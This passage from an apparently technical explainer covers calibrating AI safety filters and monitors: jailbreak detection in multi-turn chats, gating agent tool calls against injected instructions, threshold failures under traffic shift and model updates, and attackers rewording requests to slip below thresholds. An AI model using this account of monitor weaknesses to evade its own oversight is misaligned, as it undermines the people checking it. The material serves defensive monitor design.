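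On average, the single thresholds flagged wrong answers about halfway through, and the e-valuators flagged them much later. The single thresholds were also faster on the other two datasets. However, each average includes only the episodes that the monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower. The comparison may therefore overstate the speed advantage of a single threshold.

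A single threshold is therefore a reasonable default, though the evidence comes from loose targets, such as the false-alarm rates of 5% to 50% in the test of token probabilities. A single threshold can also limit the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate, which e-valuator can't do. When Schirmer and colleagues did this on the mathematics problems, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. They count a miss only when an unsafe episode triggers no alarm at all, so an alarm counts as a success even if the user has already read the harmful text.

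### Stopping a conversation before the harmful reply

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, count late alarms as misses. Their November 2026 method is for attacks that spread over several turns, in which each message may look innocent by itself. It scores every reply before the user sees it and ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold. An attack succeeds if the user sees even one jailbroken reply. (Their scores fall as suspicion rises, so the description here reverses them.)

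Calibration uses malicious conversations in which someone has marked the first jailbroken reply. For each one, the operator records the highest score up to and including that reply. The conformal rule sets the threshold t as high as the limit on successful attacks allows. For example, with 416 conversations and a 5% limit, up to 19 of them may get through. If the model refuses an attack on its own, the attack counts as blocked, so the guarantee covers the model and the monitor together.

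The guarantee caps the share of malicious conversations in which a harmful reply gets through, so it limits the attack success rate directly, however rare attacks are. A monitor could meet a cap over all conversations without stopping any attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alarm lets harmful replies through in at most 0.01% of conversations, well below a 1% cap.

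Turns don't have to be exchangeable, so attackers can change tactics during a conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose red-teamers at random from a pool and hire them to attack the model. The guarantee would then cover future attackers from the same pool.

Tests of the method used conversations in which an automated attacker tried 13 strategies against Gemini and GPT models, as well as attacks written by human red-teamers. Each dataset had one version in which the target model kept its normal safety behaviour and another in which it was instructed to comply more readily. The calibration sets contained 168 to 416 malicious conversations. The tests found no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting.

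Their best scores combined an existing safety classifier with a measure of how unusual each turn was compared with harmless ones. This table shows how many attacks succeeded when the threshold ended 5% of harmless conversations.

| Attacks | Target model | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | normal | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human-written | more compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% |
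| Automated, Gemini | normal | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Automated, Gemini | more compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Automated, GPT | normal | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Automated, GPT | more compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The human-written test sets have fewer than 90 attacks each, so those figures have margins of error of about 10 percentage points. Even so, human-written attacks were clearly harder to stop. For the more compliant model, the setting that ended 5% of harmless conversations was guaranteed to block only 44.5% of these attacks. To guarantee blocking 95%, a developer would have to end many more harmless conversations.

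Zhang and colleagues also report that the guarantee holds with as few as 15 malicious conversations. The guarantee applies to the average across samples, and individual samples can be much worse. With 15 conversations and a 10% limit, the rule allows no successful attacks in calibration. If every conversation in the sample includes a jailbroken reply and no scores tie, the true attack success rate averages about 6% but exceeds 10% in one sample out of five. For any limit below 6.25%, the rule ends every conversation at the start.

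When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten strategies and tested on the other three, the success rate sometimes exceeded the limit.

### When a block changes what happens next

Conf-Guard ends the conversation at the first alarm. Until then, the conversation is the same as it would have been without the monitor, so recordings made without the monitor are enough to calibrate it. Such recordings are not enough for a gate that blocks one tool call and lets the agent continue. After a block, the agent may give up, retry, or do something harmful that it would never have tried otherwise, and ungated logs contain none of these reactions.

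Ray proves that this can make the logs useless for predicting how well a gate will perform. For example, two agents might each take up to two steps. The first step is a violation 10% of the time, and the judge gives every step the same score. If the gate allows the first step, both agents always take a harmless second step. If the gate blocks it, the first agent still does nothing harmful, but half of the second agent's next proposals are violations.

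Without a gate, the two agents produce identical logs and judge scores, so no method that uses only this data can distinguish the agents. To prevent every violation, the gate has to block the first step for both agents, which stops an average of 0.9 harmless steps per episode. For the second agent, it also has to block the next step, which raises the average to 1.4.

Ray measured the effect by running an agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the attacks were instructions hidden in the results of its tool calls. Each condition had 949 episodes.

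| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly stopped most attacks, but it also greatly hindered the agent's work. In 560 of the episodes, the agent did office tasks on which no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate blocked 85% of the calls in those episodes, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

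Ray then reran the other 389 episodes and compared them one by one. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and five succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocking, which sent the agent down a different path, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs. On the same 389 episodes, successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second, while those with the strict gate rose from 4 to 9. The proof doesn't depend on these counts, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain.

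Feedback also undermines the usual calibration rules, which rely on a stricter threshold never letting more attacks through. That may not hold if blocking one call can lead to a successful attack later. An operator can avoid the problem by ending the episode at the first alarm, but then a false alarm ends a harmless task.

Otherwise, the operator has to test the gate while it is running. They can fix a short list of thresholds, run the agent on separate attack episodes with each one, and apply the Bonferroni or fixed-sequence tests from the previous section. Each threshold needs its own runs because the agent may behave differently when the threshold changes. With ten thresholds, a 5% cap on successful attacks and a 5% failure probability, the Bonferroni test needs at least 104 independent attack episodes for each threshold, or 1,040 in total.

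## When deployment traffic differs from the calibration sample

Every guarantee so far assumes that new traffic comes from the same distribution as the calibration sample. Bista and colleagues, for example, guarantee their phishing threshold only for exchangeable data and claim no robustness to arbitrary changes. In deployment, misuse can become more or less common, the mix of inputs within the harmless or harmful class can change, and the operator can change the definition of harm.

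### Prevalence, mix and definition

A change in prevalence alters precision but not the false-alarm or miss rate. It can also change errors as a share of all traffic, so a cap on that share may no longer hold.

A change in the mix of requests within a class changes the error rates. Suppose 10% of harmless requests are medical, and the filter flags 4.5% of those and 0.6% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.99%. If medical requests grow to 40% of harmless traffic, the rate rises to 2.16%, even though the filter still flags the same share of each kind of request.

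Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured this effect on jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC* (2026). They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts in the ToxicChat collection, depending on which of four chat models it was guarding. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the rate to about 9%. But when they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-alarm rate stayed below the rate with the Dolly threshold, so sample size wasn't the main cause. MTK also uses other Dolly prompts as reference examples, which lowers the scores of Dolly prompts, but two detectors that don't use them also exceeded 5% with all four models.

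Calibrating on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also cut the average share of attacks caught on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection had therefore come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

Even a strict threshold can raise false alarms on new kinds of request. In Xiao's test of agent messages, one of the thresholds that did so was so strict that it caught only 1 of the 19 replies it was meant to catch, while a lower threshold had caught 11.

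When the definition of harm changes, error rates can change even if the traffic doesn't. Suppose a filter misses 20 of 1,000 stored attacks, or 2%. The operator then bans a kind of financial advice that used to be allowed, which adds 100 examples to the harmful set, and 60 of them score below t. The miss rate is now 80 of 1,100, or 7.3%, although the text and scores are the same. Someone has to relabel the affected examples, because unlabelled traffic doesn't show what the new policy bans.

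### The total-variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let P be the old distribution of harmless inputs and Q the new one. "The score exceeds t" is one such event, so its probability can differ by at most the distance:

false-alarm rate on Q ≤ false-alarm rate on P + TV(P, Q).

The same argument with harmful inputs bounds the miss rate, and the bound also holds for average losses between 0 and 1.

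The bound is nearly useless when the target is low. With a 0.1% target and a distance of 1%, it allows a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, eleven times the target. The rate can actually rise to about that level if 1% of the new harmless traffic is a kind of request that never occurred before and all of it scores above t. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that would mean about 11,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

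Showing that the distance is tiny is no easier than measuring the new false-alarm rate directly, because an upper limit on the distance implies an upper limit on that rate. The bound is still a useful warning that a frozen threshold has no guarantee at 0.1% unless the traffic is almost unchanged.

### Reweighting the old examples

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, they can correct for it without labelling new examples. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common an input x is in the new harmless traffic as in the old. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example this weight and take a weighted quantile of the scores. For a false-alarm cap, t is the lowest threshold for which

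(total weight of examples scoring above t + w(x)) / (total weight of all examples + w(x)) ≤ α,

where x is the new input. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal rule. The proof changes the earlier one-in-six argument in one place. Given the n + 1 units in no particular order, the chance that a given one is the new unit is proportional to its weight. The threshold depends slightly on x, but using the largest possible weight for every input gives a single, more cautious threshold.

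Suppose a calibration sample contains 10,000 harmless requests, 1,000 of them medical, and medical requests will rise from 10% to 40% of harmless traffic. Each medical example gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each of the others gets 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The weights add up to 10,000. With a 1% target, the unweighted rule allows 99 flags. If those are 45 medical requests and 54 others, their total weight is 216, which means a false-alarm rate of about 2.2% on the new traffic. The weighted rule allows a total weight of only 96, so the operator raises the threshold t until, say, 20 medical requests and 24 others remain above it.

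Weighting makes the sample behave like a smaller one. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard approximation for the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 10,000²/20,000 = 5,000, half the actual size. If only 10 of the 10,000 calibration requests had been medical, each would have a weight of 400 and the effective size would be about 62. A new medical request would then have 3.8% of the total weight by itself, so at a 1% target the rule would have to let every medical request through.

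In practice the ratios are unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new, unlabelled ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a 10% target for prediction errors. After they changed the mix of inputs, the ordinary method was wrong 17.8% of the time, compared with 9.2% using the true weights and 9.0% using estimated ones. Weighting made results vary more from sample to sample, by about as much as expected from the effective sample size. One of their classifiers sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

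The method assumes that the weights are right, that every kind of new input already appears in the old distribution, and that any given input still has the same label. A cap on misses is much harder to reweight than a cap on false alarms, because unlabelled traffic is a reasonable stand-in for harmless traffic as long as misuse is rare, but there is no such stand-in for harmful traffic. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same kind of weights to changes in how common each class is, but a cap on one class's error rate doesn't need weights for those changes.

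When traffic drifts gradually and nobody can estimate the ratios, the operator can give older examples less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting loss in the guarantee by a weighted sum of total variation distances, so the loss is small if the heavily weighted examples resemble current traffic. If each example gets 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the effective sample size is at most 199, and the rule can't meet any target below 1%, however long the log is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also warns that results vary more between samples as the effective size falls.

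### A separate threshold for each group

An operator who doesn't know the future mix can calibrate separately for medical requests and for all others. If the false-alarm rate is below 1% in each group, it is below 1% for any mix of the two. In the example, the conformal rule would allow 9 flags among the 1,000 medical requests and 89 among the other 9,000. The medical threshold would be higher than before, so the filter would miss more harmful medical requests.

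Every group needs its own minimum sample. For a 0.1% target and a 5% failure probability for each group, ten groups need 2,995 harmless examples each, or 29,950 in total. If the 5% has to cover all ten groups together, each needs 5,296. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, collecting 2,995 examples from it takes about 300,000 random draws, unless the operator can sample from the group directly.

Group-wise calibration assumes that traffic within each group stays the same, no new groups appear, and the filter can identify each input's group. If the filter can't identify the group, the operator can apply the highest group threshold to every input, which keeps false alarms under the cap in each group but misses more attacks.

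*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) applies this idea to AI agents' tool calls. For example, a call to send an email has fields for the recipient and the body. Hidden text on a web page may reasonably influence the body but shouldn't set the recipient. The paper's gate therefore sets a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as target (recipients and accounts), credential, command or content. The gate allows a field if the field's score for untrusted influence is at or below the threshold for its role.

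A single cap on the violation rate across all fields can hide failures in a rare role. Target fields were about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall cap could allow violations in about 8% of them. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, a single threshold with a 10% cap allowed every attacked target field, even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%.

Rahman and colleagues tested frozen thresholds by replaying recorded runs of six models, with a cap of 2% of target fields. The attacks or the model had changed in eight conditions, and the agent used a set of tools absent from calibration in 24 others.

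| Frozen thresholds | Changed attacks or model: share of tests within the cap | New tools: conditions within the cap | New tools: harmless fields blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, without the conformal rule | 66% | 14 of 24 | 9% |
| One, with the conformal rule | 58% | 12 of 24 | 39% |
| One per role, without it | 100% | 19 of 24 | 33% |
| One per role, with it | 100% | 24 of 24 | 42% |

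Separate thresholds clearly did better, but this may be partly because they were stricter. Traffic can change a lot before a gate that blocks 42% of harmless fields exceeds a 2% cap. In the main comparison, 9.9% of tasks succeeded when the gate rejected flagged calls, compared with 27.2% with a simpler threshold and 35.1% with no defence. Recalibrating on the changed data restored the formal guarantee but didn't improve the observed results, with 97.5% of tests within the cap.

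Credential fields were too rare to have their own threshold. Each calibration set had at most 22 of them, and a 1% cap requires at least 99 under the average guarantee. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, and they point out that the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole.

Their main error rate also depends on prevalence, because its denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. In the data, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. Where attacks are rare, the 2% cap would offer little protection, for the same reason that a cap over all conversations offers little. They describe a version that avoids this problem by calibrating only on attacked fields.

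They suggest estimating the total variation distance from rescored runs and recalibrating when it nears the level at which a frozen threshold fails. In their test with noisy scores, the per-role threshold set without the conformal rule exceeded the 2% cap at a distance of about 0.41. But the correlation between distance and violations was only 0.10, so distance alone would be a poor trigger for recalibration.

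### An audit of four activation monitors

Gao's October 2026 audit tested whether probes that rank examples well also work as alarms. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Gao set thresholds with the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence, froze them, and ran each monitor on test data. The results below are for the main activation probe in each setting.

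| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Negative units for calibration | AUROC | Caught, 5% cap | Caught, 10% cap | False alarms on test, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | the input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| LASR | the model will refuse | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | the agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
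| ST-WebAgentBench | the browser agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.874 | none certified | none certified | none certified |

Adding text features to the probe raised its AUROC on Models Under Pressure to 0.957 and its detection rates at the two caps to 64.2% and 74.2%. A different AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the 5% cap it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed an attack. Gao had decided in advance to require 80% detection at both caps, and no monitor achieved this.

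Gao's analysis separates three conditions, which also make a good checklist for anyone reading a claim about a monitor.

1. **Enough data.** Are there enough independent negative units to certify the target? ST-WebAgentBench had 23, while a 10% cap needs 29 and a 5% cap needs 59. The lowest cap that 23 units can certify is 12.2%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and Gao doesn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.
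2. **Separable scores.** Does a threshold that meets the cap catch enough? LASR had plenty of calibration data but still caught only 71.9% at the 5% cap. Moving more of its data into calibration didn't help.
3. **Matching traffic.** Do new negative units score like the calibration units? On AgentDojo, the calibration data certified a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9% for the 10% threshold, but the test rate was 18.7%.

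More calibration data of the same kind helps only with the first condition. A better score can fix the second, though its AUROC may not be higher. When Gao trained a LASR probe to do well at low false-alarm rates, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918 while detection at the 10% cap rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt at the 5% cap reduced detection.

Pooled rates can also hide differences between groups. On AgentDojo, a text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% cap, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

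### Testing for a mismatch

Bad luck in the calibration sample or the test is unlikely to explain the AgentDojo result. The threshold t was the fifth-highest of 100 negative calibration scores, and 14 of 75 new negative cases scored above it. Gao's check, which allows for chance in both samples, assumes that all 175 scores are independent draws from one distribution. The number of new cases above t then follows a beta-binomial distribution, BetaBinomial(75, 5, 96), with a mean of 3.7, and the chance of 14 or more is 0.17%.

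The same number comes from counting. Sort all 175 scores from highest to lowest. At least 14 new cases score above the fifth-highest calibration score exactly when the top 18 scores include at most four from calibration. If the two samples match, every choice of 18 scores is equally likely to be the top 18, so

P(14 or more) = Σ C(100, j) · C(75, 18 − j) / C(175, 18), summed over j from 0 to 4.

On average, about ten of the top 18 scores would come from calibration. For other samples, if t is the r-th highest calibration score and there are k new flags, the operator takes the top k + r − 1 scores and calculates the chance that at most r − 1 of them come from calibration. Ties can only make the true chance smaller.

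Gao ran three monitors at two caps on AgentDojo, which makes six comparisons. Even after multiplying by six to allow for this, the chance of a gap this large is only about 1%. A mismatch is therefore likely, though the test can't identify its cause. One possibility is that cases sharing a user task get similar scores. Gao kept each user task entirely within one part of the data, so the 175 cases may carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, which would make a large gap more likely by chance.

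### Replacing the guarded model

A probe reads the guarded model's activations, so replacing the model can change every score even if users behave as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes and their 1% thresholds, then swapped in updated versions of open models.

Nine comparisons mostly tested the switch from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In nine further comparisons, mostly between instruction-tuned versions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one, the update from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. That update cut the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth of its earlier level, but it also cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC moved by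 no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a team that tracked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting a new 1% threshold from the scores. This required no new labels and brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. However, the method has no finite-sample guarantee. With 1,000 stored prompts, it allows up to ten at or above the threshold, while the order-statistic rule with a 5% failure probability allows up to four above it.

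Some updates also damage the probe's ranking of examples, which changing the threshold cannot repair. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counted how often a frozen probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05. This happened in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases after quantization (storing a model's weights or activations at lower precision), depending on the method, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points across all updates.

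In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by using unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new model's activations to the old one's. Such a map repairs the ranking but not necessarily the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator should therefore repair the probe before resetting t.

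The same applies when the scoring model changes. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for deciding when an assistant should offer help, and the threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across them.

### A schedule for recalibration

Some changes are known in advance, and the operator can recalibrate before they reach users.

| Change | What to do before launch |
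|---|---|
| Guarded model replaced, fine-tuned or quantized | Score the stored harmless prompts and attacks again and reset t. If the filter reads replies, generate and label new ones. |
| Scoring model or judge prompt changed | Score all stored examples again and reset t. |
| Definition of harm changed | Relabel the affected examples, add new ones if needed, and reset t. |
| New country, product or user group | Collect harmless examples from it and calibrate on those. |

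To do this, the operator has to keep the text of the calibration examples, since the old scores are useless after a model change.

Other changes come without notice, so the operator also needs a rule for when to stop trusting the current threshold. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that such a rule should ignore harmless changes and allow continuous checking without extra false warnings. For a 0.1% false-alarm cap, a simple rule of this kind uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies the sequential monitors in the previous section.

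1. Each month, draw 20,000 exchanges at random from different users, and have someone read the ones that the filter flagged.
2. Start a running number at 1. Go through the exchanges in order, multiplying the number by 3 for each false alarm and by 0.997/0.999 (about 0.998) for each exchange the filter passed. Skip correct flags.
3. If the number reaches 240, stop relying on the threshold and recalibrate. Otherwise, start again at 1 the next month.

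If the true rate is at most 0.1%, the number doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 240 in a given month is at most 1/240, and the chance of a needless recalibration over 12 months is at most 5%. The factors come from comparing a rate of 0.3% with one of 0.1%. If the rate rises to 0.3% before the month starts, the rule takes an average of 4,200 to 5,100 exchanges to detect the change, which means reading about 15 flags. At 1%, it takes an average of 610 to 730 exchanges. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relationship for its own test, whose delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

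Without the monthly restart, a long run of good results would push the number close to zero and delay the warning. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average risk since monitoring began, so earlier good months can also hide a recent rise.

This rule can't detect a rising miss rate, because people read only the exchanges that the filter flagged. To detect one, the operator needs fresh attacks from a source that doesn't depend on the filter, such as new red-teaming or user reports.

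After a warning, the operator should draw the new calibration sample from traffic that arrived later, because the exchanges that triggered the warning contain unusually many false alarms. If the operator allows for up to 12 recalibrations a year with a total failure probability of 5%, each recalibration can have a failure probability of about 0.4%. For a 0.1% cap, this raises the minimum from 2,995 harmless examples to 5,478 and lowers the number of flags allowed in 10,000 examples from four to two. The threshold then stays fixed until the next warning or planned change. The section on live updating covers thresholds that move continuously.

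Recalibration should stop if the new threshold meets the false-alarm cap but misses too many of the stored attacks. Another sample of the same traffic would give nearly the same threshold, so the operator has to improve the filter's scoring instead.

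## When inputs are written to get past the filter

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell someone how to make a toxic gas, and the person rewords the question until one version gets an answer. The person kept that version because it scored below t, so it isn't a random draw from harmful requests. The calibration examples weren't chosen this way, so the request isn't exchangeable with them, and the earlier guarantees on the miss rate no longer hold.

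A cap on false alarms usually still holds when attackers write inputs to get past the filter. Users have little reason to make their harmless prompts look harmful, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. One exception is an attacker who plants suspicious text on a web page so that a filter stops other people's agents.

### The lowest score an attacker can reach

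A guarantee on misses is still possible if the attacker can make only a known set of changes. For a harmful request x, let A(x) be the set of texts the attacker could send instead, including x itself. The request's worst-case score is

s_low(x) = the lowest score of any text in A(x).

The attacker can get x past the filter exactly when s_low(x) is at or below t. The operator can replace each harmful example's score with its worst-case score and apply the order-statistic rule as before. With 1,000 harmful examples, a 5% cap on misses and a 5% failure probability, t is still the 39th-lowest of these scores. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the filter and the threshold, because s_low(x) is already the score of the attacker's best choice from A(x). Only the original requests have to be independent draws from one distribution.

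The sample size stays the same, but the threshold drops. Here are the five harmful requests from the first section, with invented worst-case scores.

| Score as written | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 |

With t at 0.50, the filter misses one of the five harmful requests as written, but an attacker can get three of them through. To get back to one miss, the operator has to lower t below 0.20, which raises the number of false alarms on the five harmless requests from one to three.

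### Why the worst-case score is hard to compute

If an attacker can add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request, and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible additions, too many to score. Kumar and colleagues' filter, erase-and-check, instead scores the prompt it receives and every version with up to d tokens removed, and it flags the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the highest score is at least the original request's score. The operator can therefore calibrate the threshold t on unattacked harmful examples.

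With a filter based on Llama 2, this method was certain to catch 92% of a set of harmful prompts, whatever the attacker added within the limit, because the filter caught 92% of them unaltered. A small fine-tuned classifier caught 100%. But the method also gives harmless prompts the highest of many scores, so it flags more of them by mistake. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts and the small classifier 2%. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, either rate would mean at least 20,000 false alarms a day.

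The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add text. A received prompt of 120 tokens, up to 20 of which may be additions, has about 20 versions to check if the additions are all at the end, about 2,400 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 10^22 if they can be scattered. Deleting tokens cannot recover the original request if the attacker has reworded it.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) compute the exact lowest score over a region of a classifier's internal activations rather than over a set of texts. Their three toxicity classifiers each end with a weighted sum of activations. If each activation can vary within a known range, the sum is lowest when each one is at whichever end of its range reduces the total. They set such ranges around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts, and every region they tested contained a point that the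 classifier would pass.

That doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, because a region can contain combinations of activations that no text produces. Kezins and colleagues can't convert these points back into text to check. The regions can also miss many toxic examples. For the largest classifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, a single region contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

### What known attacks can measure

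Most teams instead run a collection of known attacks on each harmful example and record the lowest score they find. The true worst-case score may be lower, so the measured miss rate is a lower bound. If testers get 50 of 1,000 requests past the filter, a better attacker could get through with those 50 and perhaps many more. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models. The most accurate one overall correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones.

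Calibrating on attacked examples preserves the usual guarantee if future attacks are equally strong. Qian and Xing (2025) study this for image classifiers in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, where an attack's strength is the most it can change any pixel. When the strength of future attacks is unknown, they aim to keep accuracy within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a 90% target. Calibrating on stronger attacks shifts the range of test attack strengths for which this works, but doesn't widen it. Attacks on text have no such scale, so an operator can't tell whether role-play prompts are stronger or weaker than what attackers will try next.

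### Adding noise to the input

Several recent methods get a bound on the worst case by adding random noise to each input before scoring it. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy versions of the original and the altered input look much alike, so the filter must treat them similarly. For images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, suppose the filter flags a harmful input with probability β over the noise. After any change of total size at most r, it still flags the input with probability at least

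Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This holds for any model.

Earlier methods had to estimate such probabilities for each input, and one leading method took about 70 to 110 runs of the model to do so. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one run. It adds noise once to each calibration example and each new input, and applies the formula to the conformal guarantee as a whole. The operator then calibrates to a stricter target. This table shows the formula applied to a filter that must keep its average miss rate under attack at or below 5%.

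| Largest change r | Miss target for calibration | Fewest harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 |
| 0.5σ | 1.6% | 62 |
| σ | 0.41% | 244 |
| 2σ | 0.013% | about 7,500 |

Guaranteeing a 0.1% miss rate under attack takes at least about 46,000 harmful examples if the attacker can change inputs by up to σ. More noise would reduce r/σ, and so the number of examples needed, but it would also make harmful and harmless inputs harder to tell apart. The guarantee is an average over both the noise and the calibration sample, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

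*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), reduces the computation needed to certify a prediction, meaning to prove that no allowed change to the input can alter it. The standard certificate they start from takes 2,000 runs of the model per image. They compute it only for a few hundred calibration images, then use conformal risk control to set a confidence threshold that replaces it. The threshold is set so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs pass this faster check after an attacker has changed the model's prediction. Each image then needs only 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. For small changes to images, the faster check approved 56% of predictions, compared with 70% for the full certificate.

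They also tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, with an attacker who can insert a few tokens.

| Inserted tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles certified, full method | 98.5% | 89.3% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| Articles approved, cheaper check | 100% | 70.7% | 45.2% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

At these rates, a safety filter that escalated every uncertified message would send 85% of its traffic to the next stage to protect against five inserted tokens, although real attacks can add whole paragraphs.

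Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a more basic objection. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for images because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular text, since any prompt that gets a harmful answer counts as a success. Attackers use role-play, persuasion and long conversations, and people still find more effective attacks than automated searches do. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models while nobody can define the set of attacks. They add that even the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

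The objection is strong against any claim that a chatbot's filter is certified against jailbreaks in general. It is weaker when the system limits what an attacker can change. For example, if an outsider can fill in only a 20-token field at the end of a prompt, erase-and-check covers everything they can write there.

### Limiting the damage instead of the changes

Ray's bound for tool-using agents requires a single number, η, rather than a worst-case score for each example. This number is the largest rise in the miss rate that the attacker's changes can cause at any threshold. The attacker may change what the judge reads, up to some limit, but not the tool call.

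The bound builds on Ray's earlier guarantee, which divides a target δ′ among the H calls of an episode, so that the average miss rate on unattacked violations is at most δ′/H. (This δ′ is a limit on risk, not the failure probability δ.) An attacker can raise that rate to at most δ′/H + η, and adding up H calls gives

share of unsafe episodes ≤ δ′ + Hη.

With 20 calls, a δ′ of 5% and an η of one percentage point, the bound is 25%. With an η of five points it is 105%, which guarantees nothing. Ray also constructs a case with independent calls in which the risk is close to the bound when the bound is small, so the factor of H isn't an artefact of the proof.

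To restore the original limit of δ′, the operator calibrates each call to the tighter target

δ′/H − η.

This is possible only if η is less than δ′/H, which is 0.25 percentage points in the example. If η were 0.1 percentage points, the target would be 0.15% per call, and the operator would need at least 666 violating calls instead of 399.

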